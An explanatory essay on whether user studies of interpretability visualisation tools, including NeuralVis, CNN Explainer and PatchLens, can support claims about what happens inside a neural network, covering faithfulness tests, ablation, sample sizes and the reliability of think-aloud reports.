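# Whether user studies of neural network visualisation tools can validate claims about what happens inside the network

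## Claims about a network's internals and what a user study measures

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. A training procedure adjusts the numbers that govern this arithmetic, called weights, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Reading the weights directly explains very little, so researchers in interpretability, also called explainable AI or XAI, build visualisation tools that turn a network's internal numbers into pictures, plots or text. Some researchers also run a user study, in which they record what participants say and do while working with the tool.

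A user study produces data about people, but researchers often claim that a tool shows something about the network, such as which parts of an image determined a prediction or what a component inside responds to. Whether data about people can support such a claim depends a great deal on what the participants had to do and what the researchers already knew about the network before the study.

### A small classifier and three ways to picture it

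For example, a network that classifies handwritten digits might take a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, which is 784 numbers, and output ten scores, one per digit. The digit with the highest score is the prediction. The first layer slides a small window of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the pixels under the window by the weights, adds up the products and replaces any negative sum with zero. A filter of 5 by 5 weights produces a grid of 24 by 24 numbers, which are large where the image resembles the filter's pattern, such as a slanted stroke. Eight filters produce eight such grids, called channels. A second layer does the same to those grids and can respond to combinations of strokes, such as a corner or a closed loop. After the grids are shrunk, 256 numbers remain, and the last layer computes each digit's score as a weighted sum of them.

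A unit is any component whose output can be read as a single number. It can be a neuron, or a whole channel if one takes the average or maximum of its grid. A unit's activation is its value on a given image. A feature is a property of the input that the network detects or represents, such as a closed loop in the upper half of the image. Anyone with access to the network can read a unit's activation exactly, but any claim about which feature that activation stands for is a hypothesis.

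A saliency map is an overlay that marks the parts of one input that a method scores as important for one prediction. Simonyan and colleagues proposed an early version in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). For an image that the classifier labels 7, their method computes how fast the score for 7, written $S_7$, changes as each pixel $x_{ij}$ changes:

$$M_{ij} = \left|\frac{\partial S_7}{\partial x_{ij}}\right|$$

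Bright spots on the map are pixels where a tiny change would move the score most. Such maps tend to be noisy. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a common alternative, Grad-CAM, which works on the channels of a late layer. It weights each channel by the average gradient of the score over that channel, adds up the weighted channels, and keeps only the positive part. The result is a coarse heatmap that one can stretch over the image. With either method, a researcher who shows the map is claiming that the highlighted regions mattered to this one prediction.

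Researchers use feature visualisation to make a more general claim, about what a unit responds to across all inputs. The method in Olah and colleagues' *Feature Visualization* (2017) starts from random noise and changes the image step by step to increase the chosen unit's activation. The resulting synthetic picture may show only one facet of what activates the unit. In one of their examples, the picture resembles the top of a dog's head. When they generated several different pictures for the same unit and looked at real photographs, they found that it responded mostly to fur texture, and also to a spoon of similar colour and texture. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars, which led them to doubt that single neurons are the right pieces to interpret.

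That doubt is one motive for the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary. In the digit classifier it would take the 256 activations $x$, compute a much longer list $f(x)$ in which nearly every entry is zero, and rebuild from that list an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|f(x)\|_1$$

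where the first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second penalises having many active entries. SAE researchers call each entry a feature, so in their usage the word means a number inside the second network and no longer a property of the image. To interpret an entry they collect the inputs on which it is largest and give it a name, such as "closed loop". The name carries two claims: that the entry tracks loops and little else, and that the classifier makes use of it. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which applies the method to image models, treats such readings as hypotheses and asks that researchers test them by controlled experiment.

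### Usable, helpful, faithful

Three claims about a visualisation tool need separate evidence. The usability claim is that people find the tool clear and pleasant to use. The performance claim is that they do some task better with it than without. The faithfulness claim is that the display accurately shows what the network computes.

Claims about a tool's usability and its effect on performance can both hold when its display is false. Suppose, as an invented example, that every 7 in the training images came from a scanner that left a bright speck in the bottom right corner, and that the digit classifier learned to raise its score for 7 whenever the speck is there, whatever the strokes look like. Its developers have not noticed. They build a tool that draws a thick coloured line along the strokes of each digit, using an edge detector that takes no input from the network. Participants look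 at faded thumbnails from the same scanner and predict the network's answers. They like the line and predict better with it, because it makes the digits legible and a 7 in these images nearly always comes with the speck. The display is still false, because it highlights the strokes and not the speck that raises the score for 7. If the developers replace the thumbnails with large, sharp images, people still like the line but no longer predict better with it.

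In another version of the example, the tool replaces the line with a table of the 256 products that the last layer sums to produce the score. The table is exact, but participants hate it and predict no better than they do without a tool. In a final version, the tool shows one correct sentence about the corner, in a cramped window that crashes twice an hour. Participants predict well, even on images from a different scanner, but rate the tool badly.

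In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg argued that researchers should define and evaluate an explanation's faithfulness separately from its plausibility, meaning how convincing it seems to people. The coloured line is plausible because people read digits by their strokes and expect a network to do the same.

Tests of faithfulness usually involve no participants. The developers could erase the speck and see whether the score for 7 falls, or switch off the units that respond to the speck (an ablation) and look for the same drop. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes these tests as proxies that rest on differing assumptions and whose conclusions can vary by task or model. Researchers disagree about whether human judgement can ever count as evidence of faithfulness.

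### What the protocols record

Most user studies of these tools borrow from human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use software. The field's standard definition of usability, from ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), is broader than the everyday meaning. It covers three outcomes for specified users with specified goals: effectiveness (how accurately and completely they reach the goals), efficiency (how much time and effort they spend) and satisfaction. Satisfaction corresponds to the usability claim above and effectiveness to the performance claim. The truth about the network affects these measures only if the researchers choose a goal that requires it, such as marking the pixels that decide the prediction. Exploring the network for ten minutes doesn't require it.

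In a think-aloud protocol, participants say what they are thinking while they use the tool, or afterwards, often over a video replay of their session. Researchers sort these comments into categories such as problems, explanations and suggestions, and usually collect questionnaire ratings as well. Hertzum (2024), in *Concurrent or Retrospective Thinking Aloud in Usability Tests*, pooled 42 comparisons of the two variants and found that people who spoke while working took longer over their tasks, while people who spoke afterwards offered more explanations and design recommendations. The method is meant to find faults in a product and does so well. For example, "I can't tell what this slider does" is good evidence about the slider. But when a participant says "I see, the network looks for loops", the comment is evidence of what they believe about the network, subject to the usual doubts about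 how reliably people report their own thinking.

A task-based study gives participants set tasks and records whether they finish, how long they take and, if there is a right answer, whether they reach it. Whether there is a right answer matters most in the design, because someone asked to mark the decisive pixels can complete the task by marking any pixels. To score the marks as correct, the researchers need ground truth, an independently known answer. In the speck example, they would have it if they had planted the speck themselves. They usually don't have it for an ordinary trained network, which is why the tool is built.

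Forward prediction, also called forward simulation, is a way around this problem. Participants predict what the model, or one of its units, will do on a new input. Researchers can easily get the ground truth by running the model, but it is only ground truth about the output. In *Micro-entries*, a review of methods for capturing what users understand about a system, Block and Ragan point out that simple prediction tasks may not reveal whether people know why the predicted result will happen.

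*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how wide that gap can be. The researchers simulated a classifier that sorted curves into two classes according to whether one short stretch held a peak or a valley, and they laid a heatmap over each curve. For some of the 200 participants, the heatmap covered exactly the right stretch. For others, it was shifted so that only 85, 70 or 55% of it did. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more. Average accuracy was 69% with exact heatmaps, 62.5% at the 85% level, 54% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%, where chance was 50%. Less correct heatmaps therefore reduced accuracy, though it barely changed between the 70% and 55% levels. But only 14 of the 51 people who saw exact heatmaps could name the pattern behind the decisions, and some participants who predicted accurately named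 the wrong one. Participants' ratings of the explanations tracked their accuracy only in the group with fully correct heatmaps. This makes ratings hard to use as a shortcut with a real network, because nobody knows in advance whether its heatmaps are correct.

A score also means little without a baseline, in which participants do the same task without the tool or with a simpler or uninformative substitute. If participants predict the digit classifier correctly 90% of the time with a tool, they might manage 90% with the bare image, because people can read digits. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) used two baselines in a study of a simulated AI that judged whether plates of food were high in fat: one group got no AI, and another got the AI's recommendation without an explanation. The remaining participants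 saw two sorts of explanation in turn, a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised and a set of four similar plates. When people made their own decisions about the food, they preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, but they were better at catching the AI's mistakes with the similar plates. In a separate experiment, where people had to predict the AI's answer, they preferred the similar plates. So usability did not predict performance on the same task, and a result from forward prediction did not carry over to the decisions the explanations were meant to support.

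User satisfaction may be even weaker evidence. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, tested an assistant that taught chess concepts and concluded that most explanations raise user satisfaction whatever their quality or correctness. If a study asks people whether they prefer a new display or no display, they will nearly always choose the display.

### Doshi-Velez and Kim's division

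Most of this literature takes its vocabulary for evaluations from Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), which sorts evaluations by who takes part and what the task is.

- **Application-grounded** evaluation puts real users on the real task, for instance doctors making diagnoses. As a baseline they recommend explanations written by other people. It is expensive, and it tests the performance claim directly.
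- **Human-grounded** evaluation keeps the people and simplifies the task, so that lay participants can do it. Forward prediction belongs here. So does forced choice, where people pick the better of two explanations, and counterfactual simulation, where they say what would have to change in an input for the model to give a different output.
- **Functionally grounded** evaluation has no participants. Researchers score the explanation on some formal proxy for interpretability, such as how few terms it contains, ideally after experiments with people have shown that the proxy means something.

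This scheme has no category for faithfulness. An explanation with few terms can be wrong, and people may well pick the wrong explanation in a forced choice. Later writers put faithfulness in the third category. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), for example, uses "functionally-grounded" to mean that an explanation accurately reflects the model. The same label can therefore mean a count of terms in one paper and an ablation experiment in another. The scheme is still in use, and *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) traces current taxonomies of evaluation back to it.

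Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote that "the claim of the research should match the type of the evaluation." A preference survey can support a claim about preferences. To support the claim that a tool helps people find the features behind a prediction, a study has to check what they found against an answer that is already known.

### How rarely anyone asks people

Much of the field runs no user studies, so there is no study to compare with the claim. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) spent three months with a professional librarian building a search of Scopus, a large database of research papers. They found 18,254 papers from the previous decade using terms for explainable or interpretable AI. Filtering these for terms that suggest testing with people left 253. The team discarded 16 as off topic, and three people scored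 each of the remaining 237 on whether it included any human experiment to test the method. 128 papers did, which is 0.7% of the original 18,254 and the paper's headline figure. Suh said in an article from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, that they had expected 30 or 40%.

The 0.7% figure is almost certainly too low. The second filter covered only titles and abstracts, and it required "human", "user" or a close variant to come just before one of these words: experiment, test, trial, evaluation, validation, feedback or interview. The list omits "study" and "participants", so the filter would miss an abstract that reports "a user study with 40 participants". It also misses the Buçinca paper, whose abstract describes "two online experiments and one in-person think-aloud study" but never puts the words in the required order. Nobody on the team read the 18,001 papers outside the filter,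 yet all of them were counted as untested. The denominator is also flawed because it includes work that never aimed to explain anything to a lay user. Suh and colleagues grant that the search could be off, but note that even a tenfold error would leave the rate at 7%.

Other counts suggest that an error of about that size is realistic. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found 97 papers with user studies in only nine publication venues over five years. Their search included "user study" and "participant", though it also used broader terms for explainable AI. Nine venues are unlikely to hold three quarters as many such papers as all of Scopus over a decade. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer a fixed set of questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in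 2023 and 2024, and its answers agreed with their own on 88% of a small sample. By that count, 11% of the papers included a user study, which is far more than one in 140 but still low for a field that promises to make models understandable to people.

The existing user studies vary a lot in what they could show. Of Suh and colleagues' 128 papers, 13 gave no number of participants. Many only asked people whether they thought the method was explainable, or which of two explanations was better when one of them contained grammatical or logical errors. Answers to those questions are evidence about the usability claim but not about the other two. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' sample of machine learning conference papers, 56% claimed some test of faithfulness to the network, about five times the share that included a user study.

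## NeuralVis: ten students asked to mark the features that decide a prediction

In *NeuralVis*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2019) described a web-based tool that lets software engineers look inside a trained image classifier. They tested it with ten students and concluded that it "can assist developers in identifying the critical features" that determine predictions. Checking this requires knowing which features those are. One of the tool's functions could have provided much of this information, but they don't report using it to check what the students marked.

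### What the tool does

NeuralVis draws the network as a row of layers in 3D, which the user can rotate and open up. When the user supplies an image, the tool runs the network on it and shows each channel's activations as a picture (Zhang and colleagues call a channel a filter).

They added two functions to this display. The comparison function lets the user pick two images and a layer and see both sets of activations. Typically, one image is an adversarial copy of the other, with small changes that make the network give a wrong answer. The user looks for filters that respond differently to the two images, hoping to see where the network goes wrong.

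With the freezing function, the user clicks on a filter and the tool runs the network again with that filter's output set to zero. If the user freezes filter $k$, the next layer computes

$$a_i = f_i\Big(\sum_{j \neq k} w_{ij}\, a_{i-1,j} + b_i\Big)$$

where $a_{i-1,j}$ is the output of filter $j$ in the layer before, $w_{ij}$ are the weights applied to it, $b_i$ is a constant and $f_i$ is a fixed function, such as replacing negative sums with zero. The sum normally includes filter $k$. The later layers then work with the changed values, and the user can follow the change through to the prediction. Zhang and colleagues call this model mutation, after a technique for testing software, but it is an ablation.

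The comparison pictures are accurate, since they show values the network computed. But a filter can respond very differently to two images without affecting the prediction, for example if the later layers multiply its output by weights close to zero. Freezing the filter is a much more direct test of whether the prediction depends on it.

### The study and its results

The participants were master's students in software engineering, who worked on their own laptops and had one hour for four tasks. They used two networks. LeNet is a small classifier, trained here on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. VGG-12 is deeper, and Zhang and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as frogs and trucks.

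| Task | Network | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the layers and how they connect | Both | All ten managed it |
| Draw some digits and have the network classify them | LeNet | All ten finished within seconds |
| Describe how the activations for two inputs differ | LeNet | Participants said they could tell which feature influenced the output, and marked some filters as important and others as useless |
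| Highlight the critical features in an image that determine the prediction | VGG-12 | None, beyond the statement that everyone finished all tasks in time |

Zhang and colleagues also interviewed the students afterwards and took from their feedback that comparing activations is critical for analysing how a network behaves.

Only the highlighting task matches the paper's conclusion, and the paper reports no separate result for it. The closest is the set of filters that students marked while working with LeNet. Zhang and colleagues wrote that these marks prove the tool gives people an intuition for which neurons matter, but they don't, because any set of marks would have completed the task. If a bug had shown each filter with another filter's activations, the students would still have sorted the filters into important and useless ones.

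The paper doesn't report how many filters each student marked, whether the students agreed with each other, or whether freezing the "important" filters changed the prediction more than freezing the "useless" ones. Agreement would have been weak evidence that the marked filters decide the prediction, because all ten students could have picked the brightest pictures. The study also had no baseline condition, such as a group that saw only the input and the prediction.

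The highlighting task was also about features in the input image, not filters, and a student who correctly marks a filter as important may not know whether it responds to wheels or to grey backgrounds. Researchers could score marks on the image itself by covering the marked region and checking whether the prediction changes, or by training a network on images with a planted cue, as some later studies did.

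Zhang and colleagues were presenting a piece of software, and they had only four pages and a ten-minute demonstration slot at ASE 2019, a conference on automated software engineering. Their study is decent evidence that the software runs and that students can operate it, but weak evidence for any claim about the features behind a prediction.

### Scoring the marks by freezing filters

Zhang and colleagues could have scored the filter marks with the tool they already had. Suppose the network classifies an image $x$ as a truck with score $S(x)$. The researchers freeze filter $k$, run the network again to get a new score $S_{-k}(x)$, and record the drop:

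$$\Delta_k = S(x) - S_{-k}(x)$$

They repeat this for every filter in the layer and rank the filters by $\Delta_k$. The top-ranked filters are the ground truth for the students' marks. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) had already used nearly the same score, on 100 photographs, to check a method for ranking filters. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) instead measured importance as the loss in accuracy across a whole set of images, both overall and for each class. The single-image score fits the students' task better because the task was about particular predictions.

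As an invented example, take a layer with 64 filters, count the 8 with the largest drops as correct, and ask a participant to mark 8. Someone who marks at random gets $8 \times 8/64 = 1$ right on average. The probability of exactly $h$ hits is

$$P(h) = \frac{\binom{8}{h}\binom{56}{8-h}}{\binom{64}{8}}$$

Guessing would produce no hits 32% of the time, one hit 42% of the time and two hits 21% of the time. It would produce three or more hits about 5% of the time, and four or more about 0.6%. So a participant with four hits was probably not just guessing. Three hits from one of the ten participants would be unremarkable, because if all ten guessed independently, there would be a 43% chance that at least one of them got three or more.

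Doing better than guessing is also weak evidence of understanding. A participant who simply marked the eight brightest filters might well get three right without understanding the network, so the study would still need a baseline group. NeuralVis also lets users freeze filters, so a patient participant could freeze all 64 in turn, write down the drops and get all eight right. That would be a success for the freezing function but no evidence for the comparison function, which is the one the students praised. Researchers could test the two separately by giving each function to a different group.

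One problem with using ablation as the answer key is that it can underrate redundant filters. If two filters both respond to wheels, freezing either one may barely change the score, because the other still supplies the information. Both then rank as unimportant, and a participant who marks them gets no credit. In *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026) removed 2,720 channels from image classifiers, one at a time, and found that the damage depended partly on whether other channels in the same layer could compensate. Where a removal did noticeable damage, they tried to reconstruct the missing channel from eight of its neighbours. This helped in 84% of cases and recovered a median of 69% of the damage. A partial remedy is to freeze all eight marked filters together and compare the drop in score with the drop from freezing random sets of eight.

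Setting a filter's output to zero has another problem. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. If a filter normally outputs around 5, changing its output to 0 may disrupt the later layers regardless of what information it carried. A common alternative is to set the component to its average output over some set of inputs.

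The choice of layer matters too. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) removed 10% or 25% of the filters from each layer of VGG-19, a larger network from the same family as the one the students used. In some layers, removing 25% reduced accuracy far more than removing 10%. Removing filters from one layer hardly affected accuracy, and for some classes accuracy improved. If no filter in a layer makes much difference, the top eight are mostly noise, and a study should not grade participants on them.

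None of this justifies doing without an answer key, but it is all reason to choose the key carefully and to check that different versions of it agree.

### What ten out of ten means

All ten students completed the tasks, but this result is compatible with a task that three in ten people would fail. If the true success rate in the wider population is $p$, ten independent participants all succeed with probability $p^{10}$. That probability is 35% at a true rate of 90% and 11% at a true rate of 80%. It falls to 2.5% at a true rate of about 69%, which is the lower end of the standard exact 95% confidence interval.

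Lewis and Sauro (2006), in *When 100% Really Isn't 100%*, compared ways of estimating completion rates from small usability tests. For a perfect result they recommend adding one to the successes and two to the attempts, which gives $11/12$, or 92%, for ten out of ten. Their preferred interval, which is less conservative than the exact one, would have a lower bound of about 75%. Both bounds apply only to finishing the task. The study can't give a success rate for marking the right filters, because nobody checked which marks were right.

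### Where the five-user rule comes from

Many people who test software believe that five users are enough, which would make ten look generous. The belief goes back to a formula for finding usability problems. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted it to five user tests and six inspections by evaluators. If one participant has a probability $p$ of revealing an average problem, the share of all problems that $n$ participants reveal is

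$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

The average $p$ was 0.31, so five participants should reveal about 84% of the problems. In *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users*, Nielsen (2000) used this result to advise web designers with limited budgets to test with five people, fix the problems found, and test again with five more. He argued that three such rounds improve a design more than one test with fifteen people.

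The formula is about faults in an interface, which researchers need to see only once. If one student in ten can't find the button that freezes a filter, the developers can move the button. To estimate a success rate, such as how often people find the right filters, researchers have to count failures as well as successes, and the estimate gets precise only slowly as they add participants.

The rule is unreliable even for finding faults. Nielsen and Landauer's own values of $p$ ranged from 0.12 to 0.58. The lowest came from an office suite, where the formula implies that five users would find only 47% of the problems. Fifteen users found 145 problems in it, but 76 of these were each found by only one user, which suggests that many more remained undiscovered. Using a single average $p$ also makes the formula too optimistic when some faults are much harder to find than others. If half the faults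 have a $p$ of 0.52 and the other half 0.10, the average is still 0.31, but five users would find 69% of them rather than 84%.

Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, tested 60 users and then drew random groups from the results. Groups of five found between 55% and 99% of the problems. The worst group of ten found 80%, and the worst group of twenty found 95%. By that standard, ten students are a reasonable number for finding problems in NeuralVis, although Zhang and colleagues don't list any.

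### What a sample of ten can show

Ten participants can show quite a lot if the researchers score their answers. Even one can show that the task is possible. In the invented example, a participant who marks seven or more of the eight correct filters has achieved a score that guessing would produce about once in ten million attempts.

A study of ten students can detect a large effect. Suppose each student marks filters for one image with the tool and for a comparable image without it, in random order. If the tool makes no difference and there are no ties, each student is equally likely to do better with or without it, and the chance that nine or more do better with it is about 1%. Nine out of ten would therefore be good evidence that the tool helps similar students with similar images. But if the tool is only mildly useful, so that 60% of people do better with it, a study of ten would reach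 nine or more only about 5% of the time. The researchers probably couldn't tell a mild benefit from none.

*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) is stricter. It found 21 purely quantitative studies with 16 or fewer participants and judged samples of that size too small for meaningful conclusions. That judgement seems right for most comparisons between explanations, where differences tend to be modest, but too strong as a general rule. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) counted 121 studies with 3 to 680 participants and a mean of 95, so ten is low for the field but within its range.

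Researchers who expect a modest effect can use a power analysis to work out beforehand how many people they need. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study of conversational guidance for people who misread AI explanations, had six groups. The researchers calculated that they needed 53 people per group, 318 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between the groups, and they recruited 320.

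A calculation of this kind cannot show that a result from students also holds for developers. Zhang and colleagues tested master's students but drew a conclusion about developers, who may know more about software and have less patience for a tool that takes an hour. Such generalisation is common. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, examined 220 user studies of explainable AI with more than five participants each, and found that 68% of the papers drew conclusions about people, users or experts in general that went beyond the population studied. Of those 150 papers, 127 gave no reason for their sample size. Peters and Carman accept that a quick study to see whether at least some users understand a display may not need one, but only 11 of the 220 papers described their study as preliminary or exploratory.

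## CNN Explainer and PatchLens: what participants say and what they know

*CNN Explainer* (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020) describes a web page that teaches beginners how a convolutional neural network (CNN), an image classifier built from sliding filters, turns a picture into a prediction. Students are the intended users of this tool, whereas in the NeuralVis study they were a doubtful stand-in for developers. The claim is different too. Wang and colleagues wanted to show that people learn how such networks compute, not that people can find the features behind a particular prediction.

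CNN Explainer runs a small network live in the browser. The network sorts pictures into ten everyday classes, such as espresso, ladybug and school bus, and gets about 71% of them right. An overview shows every unit's activations as a heatmap. Clicking on a unit opens an animation of the filter sliding over its inputs, and another click shows the arithmetic with the real numbers. These numbers come straight from the network, so there is little reason to doubt the display, but what people learn from it is still an open question.

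### Sixteen students thinking aloud

Wang and colleagues recruited 16 students, 14 of them graduate students, who wanted to learn about CNNs. They rated their existing knowledge of CNNs at 2.06 on average, on a scale from 0 to 5. Each student met a researcher over video for about 50 minutes. The researcher gave a five-minute overview of CNNs and a three-minute tutorial on the tool. The student then explored it freely while thinking aloud, with a checklist of features to try, and could ask questions. A usability questionnaire and an interview followed.

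On 7-point scales, every average rating was above 6 except the one for "easy to understand". The animations got the highest rating, and nine students praised the transitions between the overview and the arithmetic. But one student didn't know where to click at first and asked for a step-by-step tutorial. Another said of the layers, "I know how to compute them, but I don't know why we compute them."

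This is good evidence for two design decisions, keeping the transitions and adding a tutorial, and a dozen more students would probably not have changed either. The evidence about learning is much weaker. Wang and colleagues concluded that participants gained a better understanding of CNNs, but they didn't test anyone's knowledge before or after the session, and they had no comparison group. The students had just heard an overview from a researcher who stayed to answer questions, and there was a tutorial article below the visualisation. The researcher and the article might have taught them as much without the animations.

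Wang and colleagues noticed that many students replayed the animation of the sliding filter but didn't report understanding convolution until they had read the text or opened the view that shows the arithmetic. The researchers suggested that the animation helps people confirm an idea they have already formed, and said that testing this would take a controlled experiment.

Some of the students' remarks, unlike their ratings, could be right or wrong. One student was confused by the view of a convolutional layer, read the annotation and then explained it: "you run the convolution on the image, then you add all those results". That is correct, except that the network also adds a constant. Another student predicted that a picture of a red pepper would produce high values in the red input channel, switched to the picture and saw that it did. If the researchers had scored all such remarks from all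 16 students, they would have had a rough knowledge test. They quoted only a selection, so readers can't tell how many students confidently said something false.

### When spoken reports are reliable

Psychologists have long argued about how far to trust what people say about their own thinking. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, collected evidence that people often misreport the causes of their judgements. In one of their experiments, 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewers asked about it directly.

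In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word association task. Those who had learned "ocean-moon", for example, were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, learning the words doubled the average frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs, but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

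Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Maier, who asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and they typically tied a weight to a cord and used it as a pendulum within 45 seconds. When he questioned them, fewer than a third mentioned the swinging cord. Some had earlier seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless. All of these people credited that hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

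Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their judgements by applying a theory about what would plausibly cause them, rather than by remembering what did. These explanations are right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. The experiments can't show how often such explanations are wrong in ordinary life, because Nisbett and Wilson deliberately picked situations in which they expected people to be mistaken.

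Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that the reliability of verbal reports depends on what the researcher asks for. In their model, people can reliably voice whatever they are attending to at that moment, whether the thought is already in words (Level 1) or is an image or sensation they first have to put into words (Level 2). For Level 3 reports, the person has to select thoughts of a certain kind or infer something they never attended to. Questions about reasons often require Level 3 reports. Most of Nisbett and Wilson's examples did too, and the questions often came well after the event.

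Reports made during a task are much more accurate. Ericsson and Simon cite a card-sorting experiment in which people stated the rule they were following on each trial. They put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. Such reports can still be incomplete, especially during hard tasks, because people tend to fall silent when they are busy. So the two sides disagree less than they seem to. A shopper who says "this pair feels softer" is probably reporting a real sensation, but may have no idea what produced it.

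In a later paper, *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (1998), Ericsson and Simon describe how to collect the reliable kind of report. Researchers should tell participants to concentrate on the task and not to explain anything, and should let them practise thinking aloud on something simple, such as multiplying 24 by 36. Participants then speak in fragments like "carry the 2". Ericsson and Simon found no evidence that speaking under these conditions changes the sequence of thoughts. But asking people to explain their thinking often changes their performance, mostly for the better. In one experiment they cite, students prompted to explain material to themselves understood and remembered it better than a control group.

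CNN Explainer's users were talking to a researcher and could ask questions, and their most impressive remarks were explanations. Some of their learning may have come from the talking, which is a problem for the claim that CNN Explainer teaches people.

Plain thinking aloud isn't always harmless either. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, found that it changed people's accuracy in two of four tasks, simple addition and a choice between gambles, and generally slowed them down. Reports made afterwards were worse, with substantial forgetting or fabrication in all four tasks. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) likewise found that people reported more, and revealed more about the steps of a decision, when they spoke during the task. Hertzum found that people in usability tests offer more explanations when they speak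 afterwards, but an explanation requires inference. An exit interview is therefore a poor way to find out how someone reached a conclusion an hour earlier, though it is a sensible way to ask what the developers should change.

### The user's reasoning and the network's

Even a perfect transcript would record only what the user thought. One student in Wang and colleagues' study looked for pictures that the network might misclassify and found a pizza with bell peppers on it. The network gave "bell pepper" a probability of 0.71 and "ladybug" 0.2. The student said the ladybug score "might come from the red dot".

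The remark is good evidence that he noticed a red dot and connected it with ladybugs, but it is no evidence that the network responded to the dot. Much like Nisbett and Wilson's participants, he saw an outcome and looked for a cause that would make sense to a person. The network might have been responding to the dot, or to something no person would think of, such as a patch of green that resembled the leaves in the ladybug photographs it was trained on.

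He could have used the tool to test his idea by painting over the dot, uploading the edited picture and seeing whether the ladybug score fell. If it had, the new score would have been the evidence for his idea, and the fact that he had said it aloud beforehand would have added nothing. Wang and colleagues rightly present the episode as a sign of engagement.

### Reading and swapping a language model's states

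*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lets people without a research background run a test of this kind inside a language model. The tool combines logit lens, which reads the model's internal states as words, with activation patching, which swaps one state for another to see whether the output changes.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. At each position $i$ in the text it holds a long list of numbers, which each layer updates. Call this list $h_i^l$ after layer $l$. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a matrix $W_U$ to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Logit lens applies the same step to the earlier layers. Leaving out a rescaling step, it computes

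$$p_i^l = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U h_i^l)$$

PatchLens shows the results as a grid with a row for each position and a column for each layer. Each cell contains the most probable token, and clicking it brings up a ranked list. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the list for "Tower" at layer 20 has "France" first and "Paris" third. This suggests that the state contains information about France, but doesn't show that the model uses it. Later layers may overwrite a token that ranks highly at layer 20, and the model may rely on information that never appears as a likely token.

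Activation patching tests more directly whether the model uses the information in a state. It needs two similar prompts, here the one about the Eiffel Tower and "The Colosseum is in the city of", which the model completes with "Rome". The tool runs the model on both and saves the states. It then runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces the state at one layer and position with the corresponding state from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Paris", replacing that state was enough to change the answer. In PatchLens, the user does this by dragging a cell from one grid onto the other.

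This is similar to freezing a filter in NeuralVis, except that the replacement is a value the model produced on a similar sentence instead of zero. One successful swap is evidence about only one layer and one position for one pair of prompts, so researchers normally repeat the test across many layers, positions and prompt pairs.

### From a workshop to a usable tool

Before designing PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop in which 13 philosophy graduate students used logit lens in a programming notebook. Ten finished, and nine of them found something potentially interesting. One student, looking for gender stereotypes, gave the model a list of pairs such as "actor: actress" and left "pilot" unpaired. Several middle layers ranked "steward" highly before the model finally predicted "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student was unsure how to draw a general conclusion from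 this.

Several students declined to give a view of the technique, or said they trusted it because of the people running the workshop. Most felt they understood language models better afterwards, but those who had been most confident in explaining them at the start became less confident. One wrote, "I think I understand a lot less about how LLMs work". Lincroft and colleagues read this as recalibration, since the same people were making competent observations. That reading is plausible, but without a knowledge test they couldn't distinguish recalibration from ordinary confusion. Either way, the drop in confidence would have counted against the tool on a questionnaire about perceived understanding.

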